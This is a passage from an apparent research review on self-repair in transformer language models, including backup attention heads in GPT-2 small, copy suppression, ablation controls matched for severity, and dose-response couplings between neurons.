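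They also tested whether backup heads respond to the same input as name movers. When they replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. That input is therefore enough to activate the backup heads, and something between that point and the backup heads normally suppresses them. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the name movers themselves cause this suppression.

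The test does not single out the name movers as the cause because, as Rushing and Nanda note, feeding an earlier stream to a later head is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between. The stream is natural, but the later head would not normally receive it at that depth. The experiment shows that the backup heads have the ability and can respond to the same input. The weights provide more specific evidence that the name movers inhibit the backup heads.

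### Heads that respond to their own output

If components signal that a task is finished, some heads should have a smaller effect when their own output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this by recording a head's output, then running the model again with that output added to the residual stream the head reads. Head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium had a smaller direct effect in the second run. They call such heads self-repressing. Adding the output at one, three and five times its original size reduced the effect in proportion.

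If a head writes less when its signal is already in the residual stream, it should write more when an earlier head does not write that signal. Self-repair would then follow from the head's normal response to the residual stream. The experiment tests only the decrease, because it adds a signal instead of removing one. It also does not show that any earlier head writes the same signal as L21H1.

The added vector may also weaken the head's response by making the stream larger, because the normalisation before the head then shrinks every other signal. This could happen even if the vector carried no information that the task is done. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size would test this. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect grows when their output is added, and heads that appear to combine both responses. The self-reinforcing heads make it less likely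 that a general effect of stream size is the whole explanation, but they also show that self-repression is far from universal.

### Heads that seem not to be repaired

Previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, which is the anecdotal evidence against iterative inference mentioned earlier. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next. An induction head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" it predicts "B".

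Previous-token heads may show no repair because the measure covers only direct effects. These heads mainly supply information to other heads, so a second previous-token head could take over completely without the measure detecting it. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this as a general limitation of their work.

Induction heads are a better test because they raise a token's logit directly. *Copy Suppression* gives a reason to expect some repair when they are ablated, though. It reports that L10H7 has the highest anti-induction score of any head in GPT-2 small, meaning that it lowers the logit of the token an induction head would predict. If L10H7 reacts to the induction heads' predictions as it does to the name movers', ablating an induction head should weaken this suppression. Either the effect is too small to notice, or the anecdotal impression would prove wrong under careful measurement.

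The other counterexample is a task that needs several heads in sequence, which Rushing and Nanda think is hard to repeat in many layers. They give the example of S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name in IOI sentences. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition, and some of those depend on previous-token heads.

That argument is plausible, but some repetition is still possible. Wang and colleagues found four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, and the layer 8 heads could in principle compensate for the layer 7 heads. Because S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers, a test would have to measure the name movers' attention rather than the S-inhibition heads' direct effects.

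If previous-token and induction heads lack repair, general robustness to lost components becomes a less plausible explanation. These heads are useful on a wide range of text, so a network trained to tolerate failures should be especially likely to back them up. The lack of repair is easier to explain if repair is a side effect, because there may be no later component that shares these heads' task or opposes their output.

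### From a present job to a reason for learning it

Gradient descent can maintain L10H7 even if no component ever fails during training, because the head reduces prediction error on intact text. Its compensation after an ablation needs no separate training, since a head that suppresses predictions will suppress less when there is less to suppress. Learned robustness is therefore not needed to explain how this head compensates, although training could have rewarded the compensation as well.

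*Copy Suppression* points out that the reason a head formed may differ from its current function. L10H7 also suppresses words related to the predicted one, such as "prison" when "prisons" has appeared, and it may have acquired this behavior after it formed. The paper offers three speculative theories of the head's origin, the first of which is the theory about tied embeddings. The second is that early heads learn to copy words crudely, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and that the suppressing head corrects them. The third is that the head prevents overconfidence, which is close to Wang and colleagues' idea of hedging.

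Their measurements fit the third theory, since L10H7 makes the model's predictions less certain and reduces its overconfidence, while most heads do the reverse. But a head that formed to correct crude copying would have the same effect. All three theories can explain the function words that L10H7 fails to suppress, so these words don't help decide between them. The team proposes checking saved training checkpoints to see whether suppression appears at the same time as copying.

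Gupta and colleagues made a related comparison in four Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they measured the strength of the copy-suppression heads and how far the intermediate preference for the right name exceeded the final one (the overshoot). The two measures broadly rose, levelled off and declined together, and in some cases both remained weak. The researchers consider this consistent with suppression developing to correct the overshoot, but not proof of it.

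Part of the match between overshoot and suppression follows from the definition of overshoot. If the preference reaches 5 and a late head subtracts 1, the final value is 4 and the overshoot is 1. A stronger suppressing head therefore produces a larger overshoot unless other components change too. Causation could also run the other way in training, with earlier heads learning to write more because a later head reduces the excess. A much better test would be to change either the earlier heads' writing or the later head's suppression during training and measure the effect on the other.

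*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on IOI sentences and found that the self-repair of name mover 9.9 increased roughly linearly with training until an abrupt shift. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit created more backup heads, but says this needs further investigation. The increase is just as easy to explain without dropout, because training on one task rewards any head that helps with it, and more heads that can move names would mean more potential compensation.

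If backup heads have an ordinary function in the intact model, it must explain both why they can copy names and why they do little copying while the name movers are active. Copying names elsewhere in the training text would explain the ability. Limiting the copying could be useful in the intact model too, because several heads that all copied the same name at full strength would make the prediction too confident. It would also be useful under dropout, where a later head should act only when an earlier one has failed. Finding that a backup head copies names on ordinary text therefore supports the view that self-repair is a side effect, but doesn't rule out learned robustness. It would help to know how often these heads copy names on ordinary text, and whether they do so mainly when the name movers are inactive.

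## Ablations matched for severity

The backup heads in GPT-2 small may respond specifically to the loss of the name movers or to damage in general. If they respond to damage in general, as in the simplest form of the artifact view, removing any equally disruptive set of heads should activate the same backup heads.

Randomly chosen heads are a weak comparison, because most heads matter little on any one task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) reports that ablating five of a model's 144 heads, selected for a copying task, had an average effect of 0.41 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.03 for random heads. None of 1,000 random draws matched it. But subtracting the same heads' effect on an arithmetic task left only 0.14 nats, within the range for random heads, so some of the effect may have been general disruption. A fairer test compares the chosen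 heads with others whose ablation does as much damage, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers.

### Measuring growth in a head's effect

Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads S that the researcher supplies, in this case the three name movers. It then ablates every other head u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed:

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

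The score is positive for a head that matters only when S is missing and zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions, however important that head is.

To measure the size of an effect, let vᵢ be the change in token i's logit, pᵢ the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities. Then

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is the same for all tokens, since this would not affect the prediction. The weights make changes to plausible tokens count most.

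Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If ablating a head lowers Mary's logit by 0.1, the size is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. If the same ablation lowers Mary's logit by 0.5 after the name movers are removed, the size is 0.04, so the head's growth is about 0.038.

Growth in a head's effect is not quite the same as compensation. Squaring removes the sign, so a head that does more harm after the name movers are gone can score as highly as one that does more good. A head's effect can also grow without any change in the head. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, yet all eight documented backups, including these two, rank in the top 20 on a variant of the score that divides the two sizes instead of subtracting them. The growth in these two heads' effects must come from how later components respond to their output.

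### What the backups add

Gong and colleagues used 96 IOI prompts in each of four samples. Removing the name movers lowered the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, but the contributions behind that gap changed much more:

| Direct contribution to the gap | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
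| Whole gap, including MLP layers | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by about 1.1. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed by about 1.2. These heads include the two negative name movers, so much of that change is probably release from suppression. Together, the two groups offset about 90% of what the name movers had contributed, and the documented backups supplied only about half of the recovery.

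To test whether the backups' response mattered, the team removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57, so the response does help preserve the prediction. This drop is about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, presumably because other components compensated for the frozen backups.

Freezing other heads could cause an equal or larger drop. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the prompt samples. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based importance score caused a drop of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. The freezing test therefore shows that the backups contribute to the recovery, but not that they are the main contributors.

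The growth score separates the eight documented backups from the 133 other candidate heads with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. However, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups. Ranking heads by their effect in a single condition works less well than ranking them by the change between conditions, with an AUC of 0.603 for the intact model and 0.758 after the name movers are removed.

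All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a score that simply ranked later heads higher would also do well. Restricting the candidates to those layers lowers the AUC only to 0.909.

### Removing equally damaging heads

For the main control, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the name gap, size of the change in the model's whole output, and average head depth. They chose the sets on one group of prompts and tested them on two others. They then computed growth scores with each set as S and checked where the name movers' eight backups ranked.

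The AUC averaged 0.40 on both groups of prompts, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 for the name movers. An AUC of 0.40 means that the backups tended to rank slightly lower than other heads. The standard deviation across the 16 sets was 0.13, so 0.94 is about four standard deviations above their average.

Sets chosen in other ways also fell well short:

| Heads removed | Loss in the name gap | AUC for the eight backups |
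|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Random heads matched for damage only | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Different heads from the same layers | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| S-inhibition heads | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.36 |

The last two rows are especially hard to explain as a general reaction to damage. Removing either group did more than four times as much harm as removing the name movers, yet neither removal activated the backups nearly as strongly. Removing the S-inhibition heads came closest, perhaps because it weakens the name movers' signal, which may partly release the backups.

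Adding unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC gradually, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four.

The match has a weakness, though, because all the measures of severity describe the output after compensation. The name movers contribute about 2.5 to the name gap, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28 because other heads make up the rest. A random set whose removal also lowers the gap by 0.28 may have contributed little more than that. Removing the matched sets could therefore have disturbed the network much less internally than removing the name movers did. The results for the S-inhibition and induction heads only partly address this objection, since the larger effect of removing them on the output doesn't establish how far the residual stream moved.

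A control can match the internal disturbance directly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) does this for image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which also move information between positions. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream. The control instead adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the disturbance has the same length and enters at the same place but no longer reflects what the block computed.

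They tested whether removing several blocks together did more damage than the separate removals added up to, as it should if the blocks can compensate for one another. They did not measure how later components responded. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model lowered its accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffled disturbances that preserved the alignment between blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. Most of the extra damage therefore depended on what the blocks had computed.

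In the four pairs of blocks with the strongest interactions, however, shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the extra damage, and only one pair did significantly worse under real ablation. Accuracy changes only when the top-ranked class changes, so two disturbances that don't change it alone may change it together, whatever they contain.

Gong and colleagues also found that removing the name movers and backups together lowered the name gap by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 expected from their separate effects. Removing random sets of the same size caused almost no extra damage. But heads that copy the same name should have outputs that point in similar directions, and random heads probably don't. Applying Kousar and Zia's shuffled control to the name movers would show how much of the extra damage comes from the size and alignment of the disturbances, and would also fill the gap in the 16-set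 comparison.

### Normalisation and the choice of replacement

Normalisation could also produce growth without any response from the backups. To remove this effect, Gong and colleagues fixed every LayerNorm scale at its value in the intact model during the ablations. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while average growth in the other heads fell from about zero to negative. Normalisation therefore accounts for up to a fifth of the backups' growth.

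The main results use zero ablation, but the team repeated the ranking with three alternatives:

| Replacement | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.961 |
| Random values with the head's usual mean and spread | 0.963 |

All three of the other replacements slightly improved the ranking, which should have weakened if it depended on zeros being unusual outputs. Their resample ablation differs from the usual kind, though, because they drew one recorded output per head, from any prompt and position, and used it on every prompt. The replacement is therefore closer to a random constant than to a natural output for the position being replaced. The AUC also measures only which heads grew most, so total compensation may still have differed between replacements. The check covers the true name movers but not the 16 matched sets.

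### Finding the same heads without ablation

Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after a knockout, so a score that measures growth after the same knockout is partly bound to match their list. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. They selected heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and whose weights copy the name they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions were exactly the name movers. After excluding heads that were nearly as strong, they had five weak contributors, of which three were documented backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new.

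The growth score identified these five with an AUC of 0.983. Across 20 versions of the list with different cut-offs, the AUC stayed between 0.970 and 0.992, so the circularity can't explain the result. Most of the heads whose effect grows already read the right name and can copy it.

Simpler measurements of the intact model identify the original eight backups almost as well. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name scores 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt scores 0.93. The backups' relation to the task is therefore visible without any ablation, even though they are hard to find by ablating one head at a time.

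The heads that react most to removing the name movers are the ones that can already do the name movers' task. This is expected if the backup heads share that task and the name movers normally suppress them. An artifact could also be specific, if removing the name movers created a particular abnormal state to which these heads happened to react, but then it would be a coincidence that the heads reacting most could already do the task.

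This explanation is compatible with both learned readings. A backup head that training selected to compensate for failures would also read the right name, copy it, and respond more to the loss of the name movers than to other damage. So would a head that learned to copy names for ordinary text. The release of an existing coupling, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, would produce an equally specific response.

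The number of name movers removed doesn't distinguish the two readings either. Removing only one is enough to identify the backups at 0.94, as the dropout hypothesis predicts, but a head that fills in whatever is missing would also respond to the removal of one.

### Evidence from other tasks

Wang and colleagues' list of backups covers only one task in one model. For a broader test, Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by removing a primary set of heads, freezing one other head at its intact output, and recording the further loss. They tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which detect repeated words), using three forms of prompt for each. They then compared the ranking by repair with the ranking by growth on separate prompts.

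The two rankings agreed more than expected by chance in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was about 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

Even for the name movers, the score predicts a head's share of the repair much less well than it identifies the documented backups. This may be partly because most heads do almost no repair, so their order is largely noise. The score's lack of a sign could also matter, because a head that becomes more harmful can show high growth and negative repair. The result for induction heads is some evidence against the earlier impression that nothing compensates for them, but a rank correlation doesn't show how much of their lost effect other heads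 restore.

The team also removed the four strongest induction heads in eight other models, together with ten heads chosen by the growth score. In every model, this harmed the continuation of repeated sequences more than removing ten random heads did. But heads chosen by a gradient-based ranking computed on the intact model were about equally damaging on average. The ten heads matter to the task, but this test doesn't show that they are backups.

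In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) report a negative result on a different task. They studied how models choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". They ranked the connections between components in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B by their importance to this choice. In each model they selected a circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

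They then removed the circuit and searched the remaining connections for another. The best one they found restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best remaining circuit restored between 2% and 6%. Removing other sets of 20 connections did far less damage, leaving at least 58% of the difference.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that there was no strong compact backup, but they caution that the test "does not rule out every possible form of distributed redundancy". A backup might involve many more connections, or appear only with other data or another measure of success. Their search also relies on gradients, and on the IOI task a gradient-based ranking computed after removing the name movers scored only 0.77 at identifying the known backups. Running the same search on IOI would show whether it can find a known backup.

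Removing the top 20 connections is informative even without the search, because every other connection stayed in place and the preference still collapsed. A severe disturbance is evidently not enough to produce effective compensation. However, the experimenters replaced each removed signal with the signal from the opposite sentence, so the rest of the network had to compensate for wrong information as well as missing information.

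The result also counts against a general tolerance for lost parts, because a model with that tolerance would probably have backups for 20 connections whose loss destroys a behaviour. It fits the side-effect reading better. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, so cutting it may leave later components without the information they need to compensate.

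## Ablations varied in size

Gong and colleagues measured each head with the name movers present and with them removed. These two measurements can't show whether a head responds in proportion to the lost signal or switches on abruptly, because the two kinds of response differ only at intermediate strengths. With half the signal left, a proportional head would show half of its full response, while a head that switches on late would show little or none.

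Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of an upstream signal in steps and measured how later units responded. They conclude that self-repair has a single mechanism, the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. Their measurements support such a coupling in most of the units they tested but don't show that it explains self-repair in general.

### The dose axis

Their prompts come in pairs that differ in a single fact, so that one statement is true and the other false. Consider a neuron with activation a on the prompt under study and a′ on its opposite. Let m = (a + a′)/2 be the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a the difference. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives it a dose of

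λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

If the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, m is 2.5 and Δ is −3. For the true statement, the neuron's normal value of 4 is a dose of +1. The midpoint, 2.5, is a dose of 0, where the activation is equally far from its values on the two statements. A value of 1, which is normal for the false statement, is a dose of −1.

Zero ablation gives 2 × 2.5 / (−3), or about −1.67. This does more than remove the neuron's signal, because an activation of 0 is further toward "false" than the activation the false statement produces. When the false statement is the one under study, a and a′ swap places, so zero ablation gives about +1.67 and strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it.

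Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, but not for every pair. If the dataset average is 2.5 and a pair has activations of 3.0 and 2.8, the dose is −4 for one statement and +4 for the other, because the formula divides by a very small difference. If three-quarters of the dataset's statements are true instead, the expected dose on a true statement is +0.5, so half of the signal remains.

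In resample ablation, the dose is that of the text the replacement came from. If that text was another true statement, the dose may be close to +1, in which case the ablation changes almost nothing.

Uncontrolled doses could explain part of the token-to-token noise in self-repair. If a unit responds with a slope of −0.5, it appears to compensate by 0.5 at a dose of 0, by 1.33 at −1.67 and by −0.33 at +1.67, provided the slope is constant over that range. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that earlier studies measured self-repair at a mixture of such doses. A direct test would be to calculate the dose on each prompt and check whether it predicts self-repair there.

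The axis applies only to a single number with a defined pair of opposites. An attention head outputs a vector, and the zero vector usually doesn't lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. The ordinary text in Rushing and Nanda's survey has no opposite prompts. Treating every ablation as a dose therefore works well for single neurons, but it works for other ablations only after the experimenter has chosen a contrast and a direction.

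### Measuring a later unit at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a statement and answered whether it was true. For each model, the team kept only the statement pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored each answer by its verdict margin, which is the average logit across spellings of the right word minus the average across spellings of the wrong word.

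One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models had an especially large effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core. Setting the core to its value on the opposite statement (a dose of −1) reduced the margin by 53% to 57%, but on average the models still gave the right verdict.

The team then measured later units, each of which is a neuron or a single direction in a component's output. The measurement nests one intervention inside another:

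1. Set the core to dose λ in the run on one statement, and to the mirror-image value in the run on its opposite. With activations of 4 and 1 and a dose of 0.5, these values are 3.25 and 1.75.
2. Copy the later unit's activation from the second run into the first. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the unit's contribution, E.

A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict at that dose, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Components after the unit can respond to the copied value, so E is a total effect, unlike the direct effects in most earlier studies. Between doses of −1 and +1, Ahmad and colleagues fit the contribution with the straight line introduced earlier,

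E(λ) = own + γλ

As before, "own" means the contribution at λ = 0, and a counterweight is a unit with a negative slope γ. Units with a positive slope are relays, which pass on the core's signal.

One Qwen neuron, which lowers the logits of words for "false", has an own value of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16 on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −2.94 in the intact model, −1.78 with the core's signal removed and −0.62 with the signal inverted. The measured values were −2.86 in the intact model and −0.50 with the signal inverted. Removing the signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by more than 1 logit, which looks like compensation, but the contribution counts against the correct verdict in all three cases.

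### Counterweights and relays

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero:

| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 |

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units from the weights alone, before running any doses, by looking for ones that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They therefore could not favour units that happened to compensate, as they could have if they had searched after ablation. But the result covers only a small sample of the units whose output is plainly about the verdict. In Qwen, the scan marked 6,310 units with such vocabulary. The team notes that the ratio of counterweights to relays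 is specific to their selection.

A switch-like response would also have a non-zero slope, so a reliable slope does not show that the response is a straight line. As a better test of straightness, the team fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a unit's range.

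These lines use separate values for true and false statements. An earlier version, which used one value for both, did worse on Mistral's half doses than predicting each unit's average. If that failure prompted the change, the half doses are not a fully independent test of the final version.

The weights provide separate evidence for the coupling. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the residual stream directions that each unit reads. Units with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over all 81 units and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. This comparison involves no ablation, so the connection cannot be a product of the intervention. However, alignment predicts the size of the slope but not its sign, and it predicts the unit's effect in the intact model about as well. The alignment is therefore better evidence that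 the units are connected than that they compensate.

The same units also responded in the base models, before instruction tuning. Some of them also responded to a second intervention, a learned perturbation spread over many layers. Of the 31 units compared, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements whether the team swapped the core, applied the perturbation or did both.

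Normalisation explains little of the response. Ahmad and colleagues measured the size of the residual stream on 50 pairs in each of three models and calculated how much rescaling alone could change a unit's contribution. For one prominent counterweight in each model, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the observed change. That maximum came at a dose of −7, and in half the cases rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. Rescaling also can't change a contribution's sign, yet on false statements one Gemma neuron went from −0.72 (opposition) to +0.61 (support) at a dose of −1. The measured rescaling factor of 1.08 would have taken it to −0.78.

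This figure is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate for normalisation. Deleting an output tends to shrink the residual stream, but swapping in an opposite value doesn't necessarily do so, and at high doses the stream sometimes grew. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not apply to deletions.

### When a counterweight changes sign

In the most striking results, counterweights come to support the right verdict. The four that the paper features, one per model, make this switch at doses of about −0.42 in Gemma, −0.46 in Llama, −0.92 in Mistral and −1.28 in Qwen. All four doses are below zero, so removing the core's signal is not enough to cause the switch. The core first has to favour the wrong answer, and the counterweight then supports the right one because it still opposes the core.

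On the fitted lines, only eight units switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it before the midpoint. All eight are in Llama and are weak, with slopes of 0.007 or less. Most of the release at a dose of 0 therefore comes from units that oppose the verdict less, or from units that already supported it and now contribute more.

The largest reversals come from extreme doses. The Qwen neuron's contribution, summed over the two statements in a pair, rose from −5.7 to +8.7, but only at a dose of −7, where the core carries a far stronger signal than either statement would produce. Most units deviate from the straight line beyond −1 because their response levels off, and only ten of the 68 stay on it. Zero ablation can easily fall outside the range where the line holds, so a unit's slope is not always enough to predict the result of a standard ablation.

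### How much a straight line rules out

The half doses could detect some kinds of switch. For example, if a later unit responded only to the amount by which the core neuron with activations of 4 and 1 fell below 1.75, the unit's contribution would be flat between doses of −0.5 and +0.5. A line fitted at +1, 0 and −1 would miss the half doses by 25% of the unit's range, compared with the median error of 9%.

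A backup that supplies the verdict only when the core gives no clear signal would be most active at 0 and silent at +1 and −1, where the core's signal clearly favours one answer. A line through those doses would be flat, so the unit would fail the slope test and count among the 13 exceptions. Seven of the 13 do have slopes near zero. They may simply be unconnected to the core, but a search for dormant backups should begin with units like these rather than the 68 that passed.

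Ahmad and colleagues also report that adding a squared term barely changes the slopes. Because the doses are symmetric around zero, the slopes would barely change even if the responses were strongly curved, so this result adds little to the half-dose test.

A more serious problem is that the half-dose test uses averages over several hundred pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, the average would still rise smoothly. Plotting the response for individual pairs would show whether this happens.

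The slopes may not be entirely fixed either. If a unit had a constant coupling to each of two core neurons, the effect of changing both should equal the sum of the separate effects. In Mistral, the effect was larger than the sum at the lowest two of the four doses tested. In Gemma, changing both at a dose of −1 produced an average response of 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.47 from the separate responses (0.34 and 0.13). Each coupling seems to depend somewhat on the state of the other core neuron.

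### Interaction effects on IOI sentences

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this kind of dependence between components directly. They measured each head of GPT-2 small in two ways. In the first, they took the run on an IOI sentence and replaced the head's output with its output from a sentence with three different names. In the second, they pasted the head's output on the IOI sentence into the run on the three-name sentence. The interaction effect is

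interaction = loss from removing the output − gain from adding it

If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the network, removing its output would lower the gap between the two names' logits by as much as adding it raises the gap. For name mover 9.9, adding the output raised the gap by 2.58, but removing it lowered the gap by only 0.29, so the interaction is about −2.28. Removing this head from the original run therefore shows only a small part of what it can contribute, as one would expect if other components make up for its loss.

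Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be written as

interaction = δₘᵀ H̄ δ_b

where δₘ is the difference between the head's outputs on the two sentences, δ_b is the difference in everything that bypasses the head, and H̄ is the average curvature of the path from the residual stream to the logit gap. If that path were perfectly straight, the interaction would be zero. If the curvature stays about the same, halving the change in the head's output halves the interaction.

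Vaidyanathan and colleagues then moved the outputs of six heads gradually from their original to their replacement values. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, with a negative sign for name mover 9.9 and a positive one for S-inhibition head 8.6. This result, from a different task and method, supports the idea of a proportional response. But the interaction includes normalisation as well as self-repair, and for head 8.6 it also reflects how much the head depends on later name movers. Because it is averaged over prompts, it could also hide abrupt changes on individual sentences.

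Distance also affects how heads rank. The rankings of heads by loss and by gain had a correlation of 0.92 when the replacement sentence only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three new names. Studies that use very different replacement texts may therefore find different amounts of compensation in the same model.

To see which heads respond to the name movers in particular, the team measured the effect of removing each head before and after they ablated all three name movers. A positive value means that the head helps the right name:

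| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The six backup heads in the table behave differently from one another. Heads 10.1 and 10.10, which already resembled name movers, hardly changed. Head 10.2 went from almost no effect to a substantial one, as a dormant backup would. Heads 11.2 and 10.7 went from hurting prediction of the correct name to helping it. These are total effects, so further compensation could hide some growth in heads 10.1 and 10.10.

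Much larger ablations had a different result. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit gap by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the gap by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push toward the wrong name, and ablating them raises the gap by 1.08. The rest of the network therefore worsens the damage from losing the whole circuit, whereas a network with a general tolerance for missing parts would compensate for it.

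### Release or recruitment

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues say that ablation only releases an existing coupling and activates nothing. Both descriptions can fit the same unit. One Mistral neuron, which is among the 52 counterweights, has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, averaged over true and false statements. It is almost perfectly dormant in the intact model, where it contributes 0.002, but it contributes 0.095 once the core's signal is gone.

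"Counterweight" refers only to the slope, so it doesn't imply that a unit opposes the right answer. Another Mistral counterweight contributes about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 without the core's signal. On IOI, Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach ten heads in GPT-2 small, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Those seven heads contribute more as the upstream signal weakens, but they don't necessarily all oppose the right name when the signal is present. A backup head that name movers partly inhibit would also have a negative slope.

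The two methods favour different units. Gong and colleagues' score is designed to find effects that grow in size. The Qwen neuron's contribution shrinks from −2.94 to −1.78 when the signal disappears, so the neuron would probably score negative even though the change helps the right answer. A search for growing effects will tend to find backups and miss this kind of release.

The remaining disagreement is about whether release explains everything. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation, a separate mechanism, contributes when an experimenter deletes a component. The amount of compensation they found also varies greatly. In Llama, the slopes of all 18 counterweights add up to about 0.10, so inverting the core's signal, a change of 2 in the dose, would release about 0.2 logits per statement, compared with an average loss of about 2.1. This sum is rough because the units' total effects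 can overlap. In Gemma, by contrast, cancelling a single neuron's response after inversion removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements and 22% on false ones.

The detailed results also come from one task, measured at one position. Ahmad and colleagues say they will release their code with the paper's final version.

For the units they tested, though, the evidence counts against the artifact view, because the response begins with small changes inside the core's natural range and a related connection is visible in the weights. The reason training produced the coupling is less clear. The Qwen neuron reduces the margin of the right verdict by almost 3 logits in the intact model, which would be a large drawback for a backup but could make sense if the neuron limits overconfidence. The nearly dormant Mistral neuron has no such drawback, and could have developed as a backup or for some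 other purpose.

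## Recovery from corrupted inputs and injected noise

If models learned a general tolerance for internal damage during training, they should tolerate corrupted text, random noise in their activations and layers run in the wrong order, as well as the loss of a component. If they tolerated only the loss of a component, compensation would look like a peculiarity of ablation, as the artifact view suggests.

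### Corrupted text

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested how well models answer when part of their input is damaged. They trained two small attention-only transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values. They also tested five language models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions. They damaged these prompts by deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the", scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences.

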